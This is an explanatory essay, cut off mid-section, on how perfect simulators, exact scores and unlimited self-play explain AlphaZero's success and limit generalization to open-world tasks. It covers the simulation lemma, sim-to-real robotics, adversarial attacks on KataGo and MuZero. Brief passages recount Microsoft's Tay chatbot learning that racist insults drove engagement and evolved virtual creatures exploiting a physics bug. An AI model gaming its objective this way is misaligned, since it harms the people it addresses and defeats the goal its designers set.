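# Perfect simulators and cheap verification as limits on generalizing from board games to the open world

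## What AlphaZero was given, and the objection drawn from it

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the London laboratory DeepMind presented in December 2017. It began with random moves, studied no human games, and within 24 hours of training was outplaying champion programs in chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had published that October, did the same for Go alone. Both programs learned by *self-play*, training on games they played against copies of themselves.

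A recurring objection is that these results reveal little about intelligence outside games. A board game has a perfect simulator, an immediate and indisputable score, and as many practice games as the computers can play. Medicine, engineering and business mostly lack these advantages. They consist largely of *open-world tasks*, meaning tasks whose rules nobody fully knows, whose state is only partly visible, and whose outcomes may come late or stay in dispute. People raise the objection in two separate debates, one about whether self-taught game champions are a sign of more general machine ability, and the other about whether greater intelligence, however it is achieved, would accomplish much in fields where facts come slowly from experiments.

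### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines one neural network with one search procedure. The network takes in a board position $s$ and returns a *policy* $p$, the probability of each possible move, and a *value* $v$, the expected future reward. In Go, the value is a forecast of who will win, on a scale from −1 to +1. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

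Improvement comes from *tree search*, the choice of a move by examining possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often than poor ones. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and walks down through the continuations examined so far, taking at every step the move $a$ with the largest

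$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached after that move, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy gave it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The second term starts out large for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as the search visits them more, so if such a move keeps leading to lost positions, the search soon tries others. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages of every move along the path. After 1,600 rounds, the visit counts give new move probabilities, $\pi$, from which the program picks its move.

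The game goes on like this to its end, where the rules fix the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game is now a training example, and the training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared error pulls the forecast towards the actual result, the logarithmic term pulls the policy $p$ towards the search's move probabilities $\pi$, and the last term keeps the weights small. Because the search looks ahead, $\pi$ is usually a better guide than $p$, so the network receives a correction at every move as well as from the final result. Once the network has learned to match its search, the next search starts from better guesses and is stronger.

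AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in about three days, taking roughly 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is over 1.5 trillion simulations. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

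Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed much of what was specific to Go. They stopped exploiting the board's symmetries, allowed for draws, and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from a noise parameter scaled to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, lost eight games to the shogi champion Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. In chess, it searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

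*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. The generality was in the training method. DeepMind used it for both Go and chess but trained a separate network for each game, so none of the skill acquired in Go carried over to chess.

### The three supplies

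The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge built into the program by hand, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The search used the rules both as a simulator, to work out the position after any sequence of moves, and to score any line that reached the end of the game.

A *perfect simulator* is a program that returns exactly the state that follows any action, from any chosen state, faster and with fewer resources than the real process. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that AlphaZero can compute exactly what the board will look like after its own move, after the reply, and so on. The freedom to choose the state matters as much, because the search returns to the same position 1,600 times to try alternatives, which no surgeon can do with a patient. The program still needs its simulator after training ends. Silver and colleagues also tested the AlphaGo Zero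 network without search, playing whichever move its policy ranked highest. It reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. This was slightly below the AlphaGo of October 2015 (3,144), despite all the games the network had trained on. With search, the same network reached 5,185. Most of the superhuman margin came from looking ahead during play, which depends on the simulator's accuracy.

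Even in Go, getting an exact score took a little engineering. Under the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, and programs that move at random stop in all sorts of positions. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal system that gives a score for any final position, and cut every game off at 722 moves. Replacing the human convention with a formal rule did almost no harm here, since good players hardly ever disagree about who has won.

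These two supplies allow unlimited practice once somebody pays for the computers. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train on them. The chips differ, so the ratio is only rough, but the vast majority of the hardware went into practice. The amount of practice a strong program needs can fall. Eric Jang, who has rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed for a very strong self-taught Go player about fortyfold in 2020.

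Go is convenient in other ways too. It is deterministic, both players see the whole board, moves are discrete, and it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. DeepMind described its approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information. Self-play has nonetheless succeeded without some of these features. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recalls two cases. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached expert level by self-play in the 1990s, although the game depends on dice. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in January 2017, although neither side could see the other's cards. Both programs still had an exact simulator, an exact score and unlimited practice. These cases are decent evidence that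 self-play does not need determinism or full visibility. They do not show that it needs the simulator, the score and the practice, because neither program was tested without them.

The two-player zero-sum format is a harder case because it provides part of the practice. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta that in self-play, whatever you discover, "your opponent immediately uses it against you." The practice therefore gets harder as the player improves. A simulator of a chemical plant would give a program as many attempts as it needed, but no opponent to keep them at the right level of difficulty.

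### Who raised the objection

Doubts about how far success at Go generalises predate AlphaGo Zero, and the early ones had other grounds. *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, a 2016 note for *Communications of the ACM* by the Microsoft researcher John Langford, responded to press reports about the original AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games. Langford wrote that Monte Carlo tree search was known to suit Go unusually well, and he left open whether the algorithm would extend to other board games. He also wrote that DeepMind's Atari-playing programs explored only locally, trying small variations on what they already did, and he suspected this was why they did badly on about a quarter of the games. He mentioned neither simulators nor scoring. AlphaZero has since answered the doubt about tree search. Chess programs built on the traditional version had been much weaker than their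 rivals, but AlphaZero combined tree search with a learned network and beat the best of those rivals. Its success doesn't address his point about exploration, because a self-play opponent that keeps improving arguably pushes the game into new territory by itself.

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, a 2018 essay, includes the simulator and the score in a list of nine properties that make a learning task easy. It argues that Go has all nine: the game is deterministic, discrete and fully observable, for example, and "cheap and easy to simulate, easy to score". The only real difficulty, according to the essay, is the huge number of possible moves. It concludes that one can safely dismiss predictions of imminent human-level AI that rest on AlphaGo's success alone, but grants that deep learning and self-play will probably extend well beyond Go.

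The list's weakness is that it doesn't show how much each of its nine properties matters. The essay's example of a game beyond the methods of the day was Dota 2, a team video game with hidden information and continuous action. OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, with a restricted choice of characters. Dota 2 lacks several of the nine properties, but a computer can run it at will and every match has a winner. The prediction's failure therefore supports a narrower version of the objection, based on scoring and practice rather than determinism and full observability.

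The researchers quoted in Quanta Magazine put forward that narrower version. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, observed that all the famous results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said simulated physics is good enough to begin training a robot arm, but it misses the details of touch, so tasks such as screwing on a bottle cap need real practice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw a huge difference between a true model of an environment and one that a program has estimated from data, especially when reality is complex. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington worried about how to define the objective. In chess, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is enough, but someone has to specify how a self-driving car should weigh speed against the law and human life. His cautionary example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot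 that was meant to engage people and learned that racist insults were very effective at this. Sutskever was more hopeful, and expected engineers to pose more and more problems as games.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputes DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. He treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate forms of representation, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost none of the first three. But DeepMind's programmers had built in tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, a way to exploit its symmetries, and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern wherever it occurs on the board. Marcus concludes that the program illustrates the power of building in the right things to begin with.

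Not every item on Marcus's list was necessary, since AlphaZero dropped the symmetries and still beat its predecessor at Go. His strongest comparison is with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, without rules or tree search. He presumes that this system could not have mastered Go, and he attributes the difference to innate structure. But tree search only works if something supplies the result of each move, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the built-in search from that of the simulator it relied on. Marcus's argument and the objection both rely on AlphaZero having been given the rules, but he counts them as knowledge inside the program, while the objection counts them as a feature of its surroundings.

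Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gives nearly the same list as the critics. His Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), names three marks of a suitable problem for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function to optimise against, and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". The search space makes a problem worth the effort, and the other two are things the system is given. The clear objective corresponds to the exact score in Go. The third requirement is looser than what Go provided, because Hassabis asks for an accurate simulator rather than a perfect one and accepts data in its place.

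That last allowance matters because Hassabis's main example, the DeepMind program AlphaFold, relied on data rather than a simulator to learn to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2018 Quanta had speculated that a machine might learn protein folding as a game, by trying to beat its own best score. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades, and a single structure could take years. The method can therefore work without a perfect simulator if other people have already made the slow observations. Hassabis concludes that very many problems fit his list, and he conjectures that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He and the critics disagree far less about what the method needs than about how many real-world problems meet those needs.

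### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the whole argument out. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Self-play succeeded at board games because it had an exact simulator, an instant and exact score, and unlimited practice.
2. Most open-world tasks lack at least one of these.
3. Nothing else in the method makes up for the lack.

*First conclusion:* success at board games is weak evidence about ability at open-world tasks.

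4. Where the supplies are missing, knowledge must come from slow observation of the world.

*Second conclusion:* in such fields, more intelligence alone brings limited gains.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes, and the backgammon and poker programs support it only indirectly. Premise 2 is hard to assess mainly because it is unclear what counts as a "lack". A simulator can be nearly right, and a score can be easy to compute but also easy to fool. Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to later work, starting with MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which searches with a model learned from experience instead of the rules. The first conclusion is also modest. If success at Go is only weak evidence of an ability, it doesn't follow that the ability is out of reach.

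The second conclusion concerns the *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more one achieves in a field by adding better or faster thinking and holding everything else fixed. It does not follow from premise 4 alone, because even when observations come slowly, a better thinker may learn far more from each one or choose far better ones to make. The conclusion also requires the assumption that such gains are small. One can therefore accept that AlphaZero proves little about the open world and still reject the claim that intelligence would achieve little there.

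Finn, Bengio and Domingos were talking about the techniques of 2018 and did not draw the second conclusion. That conclusion belongs to an older dispute over how suddenly AI could surpass people, mainly between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the economist Robin Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for sudden gains, since it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and guessed that the next argument against his view would appeal to the world's stock of hard-to-learn "empirical bits".

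Hanson's actual reply in 2017 was that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like existing superhuman methods for sorting lists and fitting straight lines to data. He argued that systems as broad in scope as a whole economy need complex combinations of many such tools, and that most of the work goes into managing that complexity. On that view, one more tool is little evidence either way, and would still be if every task in the economy came with a perfect simulator.

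## What a perfect simulator supplies, and what an imperfect one costs

A program that implements the rules of Go supplies four things: correct transitions from one state to the next, the freedom to return to any state and try a different action, speed, and failures that hurt nobody. Real processes also supply correct transitions. When a company raises its prices, for example, it sees how its customers actually react. But it can't go back to the moment before the increase and try a different price, it has to wait for the results, and a mistake can do real harm. A computer model of the company removes these three limits, but its transitions are only estimates. Open-world learning therefore involves a tradeoff between accurate experience that is slow, risky and unrepeatable, and plentiful experience that may be wrong.

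A Go search can restart from the same position and compare different moves directly. A company that raises its prices in March never finds out how March would have gone without the increase. Randomized experiments are a partial substitute for restarting. A web retailer can show two prices to two random groups of customers, and medical researchers can give one group of patients a drug and another a placebo. But these methods compare different people, so they need many of them to detect an effect that a restart would reveal at once. A general has even fewer ways to compare choices, because after a battle the troops, the ground and the enemy's expectations have all changed.

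Speed matters because learning takes so much practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At two hours a game, two people playing without a break would need over 1,100 years to play that many. A hospital can treat many patients in parallel, but a five-year survival rate still takes five years to measure.

AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because losing a simulated game harms no one, but a doctor can't begin with random prescriptions. Because practitioners are careful, anyone who builds a simulator from their records has little evidence about what reckless or unusual actions would do.

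Hassabis told VentureBeat in December 2018 that board games are easy in some ways because "the transition model between states is very well-specified and ...". He called the real world "much more tricky", in remarks excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*. How much this difference matters depends on how quickly small errors in predicting transitions add up.

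### How small errors grow

The standard answer in reinforcement learning theory is the *simulation lemma*. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for a process with states and actions. At each step, a policy $\pi$ chooses an action in the current state $s$. The action yields a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a next state with probabilities that depend on $s$ and the action. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from $s$ onwards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. This sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which also serves as an effective horizon of about 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

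The simulator has the same states and actions but its own rewards and probabilities, and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of the same policy inside it. Two numbers describe how wrong it is. The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest gap between real and simulated expected reward. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest gap between real and simulated next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. If a simulator shifts 1% of the probability from the right state to a wrong one, the first probability is 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. The lemma states that

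$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The reward error enters once per step, so its term grows in proportion to the horizon. The transition term grows with the square of the horizon, because a transition error at any step can make every later reward wrong. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward errors as mild compared with transition errors.

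With perfect rewards and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the lemma allows an error of up to 0.9 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee at all. Lobel and Parr showed that this second figure is too pessimistic. The older proof counts as if the simulator could misplace a further share of its probability at every step, even after it had none left to misplace. Their corrected bound is

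$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which gives about 0.83 and 49.7 for the same two cases. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also constructed a process that reaches the bound exactly. In it, one state pays a reward of 1 forever, while the simulator leaks a little probability at each step into a state that pays nothing. In the worst case, then, a simulator that is 99% right at each step is wrong by half over a horizon of 100.

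A simpler calculation shows the same growth. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time at each step, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. The probability that it has made no error is $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$ after 5 steps, 0.61 after 50, and 0.05 after 300. To be as reliable over 300 steps as it was over 5, it would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about sixty, to one error in about 5,970 steps. An exact simulator makes no errors, so its reliability doesn't fall as the game gets longer.

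Both assumptions in that calculation can fail. Many errors are recoverable, because the learner can look at the real world again. A controller that observes the true state every five steps and then replans relies on only five steps of simulation at a time. Errors can also be correlated, which is less helpful. A simulator with the wrong friction is wrong wherever friction matters, so averaging over a million practice runs will not remove the error. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly splits the total error into wrong responses in the right state and drift into the wrong state. A medical simulator might wrongly predict how patients at a given stage of a disease respond to a drug, or it might have the patient at the wrong stage. Examining the patient again corrects only the second kind of error.

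### Why optimization makes the errors worse

The lemma compares one fixed policy in two worlds. Planning is riskier, because a planner searches the simulator for the policy that scores best there and then uses it in reality. Lobel and Parr note that the resulting loss can be up to twice the error in value, because the simulator may underrate the truly best policy by the full error and overrate the chosen one by the same amount. In the 100-step example, this guarantees only that the planner loses no more than 99.5 out of a possible 100.

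Searching also favors plans that the simulator overrates. If 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one independently with an average error of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the plan that looks best will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With a million plans, the figure rises to 4.9, because a larger search finds larger errors. If the plans also differ in real quality, the search finds good ones too, and whether the result is worth having depends on whether quality or error varies more.

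In the 1990s, for example, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to breed virtual creatures that swam fast. Some evolved to twitch their body parts rapidly, which exploited a flaw in the physics program that nobody would have found by watching ordinary swimming. The twitching built up numerical errors that pushed the creatures along at impossible speeds.

A second version of the simulation lemma, also described in the *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, captures part of this. It measures the simulator's accuracy on its training data and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that gathered the data. A simulator fitted to records of ordinary medical care may predict ordinary care well but be worthless for a treatment no doctor has tried. Yet a planner searching for something better than ordinary care will often propose such a treatment. *Theoretical Foundations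 and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason not to expect a tighter bound, and argues that improvement has to come from changing what the simulator is trained to get right.

### Lee's argument that simulators are made of data

The journalist Timothy B. Lee draws on these difficulties in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, a reply to a reader named Isaac King. King had suggested that the real world is like chess with more possible moves, because it follows the simple deterministic rules of physics, and that one could therefore simulate it and train a neural network on the results. Lee agrees that this works for some mechanical tasks, but he objects that people must collect a lot of data from the world before they can make an accurate simulator, so simulation does not remove the need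 to collect it.

Lee's first case is driving. By 2021 Waymo, the self-driving car company, had reported 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, which is about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Lee accepts that its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they still had trouble with odd traffic patterns and with directions from police officers and firefighters. He argues that properly simulating an officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain. Waymo has to make simplifying assumptions instead, and these limit what its software can learn from practice.

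War planning is harder still. A government planning an invasion of Taiwan could build a detailed model of the strait and simulate wars in it, but would not know all the starting conditions, such as hidden weapons, the morale of the soldiers or how American public opinion would respond. Even a simulator with perfect rules would need the right starting state, which in Go is fully visible on the board. The government also could not check its model the way Waymo can check its simulator against millions of miles of real driving, because nobody can hold practice invasions.

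Simulating a rocket doesn't require modeling crowds of people, but Lee thinks unknown unknowns still make it difficult. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers must decide what to leave out, and to do that well they need to know how rockets fail. For example, fuel may slosh in a tank and push the rocket off course, or someone may order a part that can't withstand the temperature. Engineers who understood such a failure well enough to simulate it could usually avoid it, while failures they haven't thought of are likely to be missing from the simulator.

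I would be too quick to conclude from this that simulation adds nothing, and Lee doesn't claim so.

His own example has a thousand simulated miles for every real one. Even when a simulator can't be built without real data, that data can go much further with a simulator than without one. The advantage depends on how much real observation a useful simulator needs compared with learning the task directly. For a rocket, much of that observation has already been done, since the simulator can reuse Newton's mechanics and centuries of measurement, but for the mood of an army, hardly any has.

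Waymo's later record is mixed evidence. Lee noted that its driverless service did not yet use freeways, but in November 2025 Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles, over five times the total real mileage it had reported in 2021. Both kinds of mileage grew as the company improved, so we cannot tell which kind was responsible. Unusual situations also remained a problem. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped in the street.

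### Simulators that were good enough

OpenAI's robot hand is Lee's own example of a success. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a system entirely in simulation to manipulate the cube with a five-fingered hand, then ran it on a real hand. An ordinary software solver chose which faces to turn, so only the sensing and handling were learned.

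The researchers knew that their simulator was wrong, and they dealt with this in two ways. First, they measured the error by sending the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one as both moved freely in the air. The joints ended up in visibly different positions. In the simulator, the two outer joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but in the real hand one bent before the other. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys, then tuned the settings until the movements matched the recordings more closely, and performance improved significantly.

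The second was to vary the simulator instead of perfecting it. Their method, automatic domain randomization, trains the network across many simulated worlds that differ in physics and appearance, and widens the range as the network improves. No single world has to be accurate, as long as the real one behaves roughly like something within the range. The optimizer is also less likely to exploit a simulator's flaws, because a trick that depends on one world's faulty physics will fail in the others. The network had a memory, and the researchers found signs that it used the first moments of a run to adapt to whichever world it was in.

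The transfer was only partial. OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26. The results confirm Lee's point that a simulator needs real measurements, but suggest that a small amount can be enough. The calibration used only recordings of an empty hand moving freely. Randomization does not remove his worry about unknown unknowns, because the engineers still choose which properties to vary.

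Plasma control is a more demanding case. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues trained controllers in a physics simulator and ran them on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The controllers adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in various shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. The researchers knew roughly where their simulator was unreliable and designed the training to keep the controllers out of those regions. The method still trailed conventional controllers in precision, because it left lasting errors in the controlled quantities, and in training time. Tracey and colleagues set out to improve both in *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2023).

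*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a University of Zurich program that trained in simulation and beat human champions at drone racing. The researchers recorded real flights to measure how the simulator's physics and the drone's perception differed from reality, added those differences to the simulator, and continued training. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest lap times. Most of its losses came from collisions with a gate or the other drone. The human pilots handled unexpected events better. They could keep flying after a collision, which Swift had not practised, and changes in lighting affected them less.

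Transfer from simulation to the real world is now fairly routine for legged robots. Around 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk, then sent it over real mud, snow and rubble, which the simulator had not included.

In all these cases, physicists already understood the basic equations, and engineers could measure where the simulator departed from the machine. A failed attempt resulted in a dropped cube or a broken drone. The only people whose actions might have needed predicting were the rival pilots, and Swift could mostly treat a race as a test of its own speed.

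Mistakes in these tasks had to show up quickly, but the tasks could still involve many steps. A two-second plasma experiment involves 20,000 control steps, and a model that was right 99% of the time at each step but couldn't recover from a mistake would have no chance of getting through them all. The controllers coped because fresh measurements arrived at every step, so errors had little time to build up before the next correction. In a company's strategy or a cancer treatment, a mistake can take months or years to show up.

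### Whether a perfect simulator is enough

The open-source Go program KataGo had serious weaknesses even though it had an exact simulator, an exact score and huge amounts of self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found them by training other programs, called adversaries, purely to beat KataGo. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

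The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules. A human scorer might well have counted the adversary's scattered stones as dead, but the formal rules left them on the board, so the territory around them didn't count for KataGo. KataGo lost because of this difference between formal and customary scoring, which hardly matters between good players.

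After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary learned a more effective one. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 *visits* (rounds of search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games even at 10 million visits, when a single move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

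KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on KataGo's growing collection of attack positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network called a vision transformer. New or retrained adversaries beat all three.

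| Version under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| No defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Attack positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
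| Attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows involve different adversaries, so the table does not show a steady decline. The 91% came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The defences stopped attacks they had already met and often made new ones harder to mount. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits, for example, won only 4% at 4,096. But most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring, which people learn to avoid without much trouble.

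A program with a perfect simulator can still badly misjudge a position it could simulate exactly. The simulator can produce any position, but self-play mostly visits those that two copies of the same player steer towards. If neither copy builds a ring and attacks it, the network gets no training in evaluating one, and search relies on its poor evaluations. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play for this reason. They found that the older type of network was not the cause, but they do not rule out a weakness in deep learning generally. Restarting from chosen positions helps only once someone knows which ones to choose, and in this case it took an outside opponent to find the weakness.

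After those tests, in August 2026, the KataGo project, whose volunteers have generated over 106 million training games since 2020, began moving its self-play to transformer networks because they are stronger and more efficient. Greater strength is not evidence that the ring attack has stopped working, and the attack beat Tseng and colleagues' own transformer.

In ordinary play, KataGo remains ahead of everyone. Before a three-game match in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He therefore took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, lost the first game and won the next two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Three games are a small sample, and Shin said he was not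 confident of beating KataGo consistently at that handicap. Still, the result suggests that the program's lead over the best human player was worth something like two stones, which gives a rough idea of the returns to intelligence where the simulator, the score and the practice are all ideal. Some of the program's skill had also passed to its opponents. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought that without ten years of training with such programs, people would have struggled even with three stones.

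## MuZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero and KataGo use a hand-written program to apply the actual rules of Go at every step of their search. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in November 2019, instead plans with a *learned model*, a neural network trained on experience to predict what follows an action. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on Atari video games. The backgammon and poker programs had left open whether self-play needs an exact simulator, and MuZero comes much closer to testing that.

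### The algorithm

MuZero has three functions, all of them neural networks. The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers that stands for the current position:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

In Go the observations are the last eight board positions, and in an Atari game they are the last 32 screens together with the joystick actions. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward $r$ and the next hidden state:

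$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The *prediction function* $f$ does the job of AlphaZero's network, giving a policy and a value, but it reads them from a hidden state instead of a board:

$$p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. So $s^3$ is the model's hidden state after three moves that nobody has played.

The tree search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, except that it starts at $s^0$ and moves through hidden states. When a simulation reaches an untried move, the program applies $g$ once to get a new hidden state and $f$ once to evaluate it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Atari scores have no fixed range, so the search rescales its averages using the lowest and highest values it has found so far instead of preset limits on a game's score.

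After each search, MuZero plays its chosen move in the real game. The game returns the true next position, which $h$ encodes for a new search. Errors in the predicted continuations therefore don't carry over from one move to the next, much as fresh measurements let the tokamak controllers correct for errors.

Training begins with a recorded game. Suppose the procedure picks the position before move 41. It encodes that position with $h$, then feeds $g$ the five moves that the players really made, one after another. At the start and after each of the five moves, it compares the model's predictions with the record. The loss adds up the errors $E$ from all six comparisons:

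$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(E_k^{\text{reward}} + E_k^{\text{value}} + E_k^{\text{policy}}\right) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the reward $u$ the game gave. The second compares the predicted value $v$ with a target $z$, and the third compares the predicted policy $p$ with the move probabilities $\pi$ the search produced at that point in the game. The last term keeps the weights small, as in AlphaGo Zero.

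In board games, $z$ is the final result and the reward term drops out, since no points arrive before the end. Atari games can last half an hour, so there $z$ adds up the next ten rewards and uses the search's own estimate for everything after them:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9}u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

Here $\nu$ is the value the search found and $\gamma$ is 0.997. All three networks learn from the whole sum at once, so a bad prediction at the fifth step can change how $h$ encodes the position at the start.

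### Value equivalence

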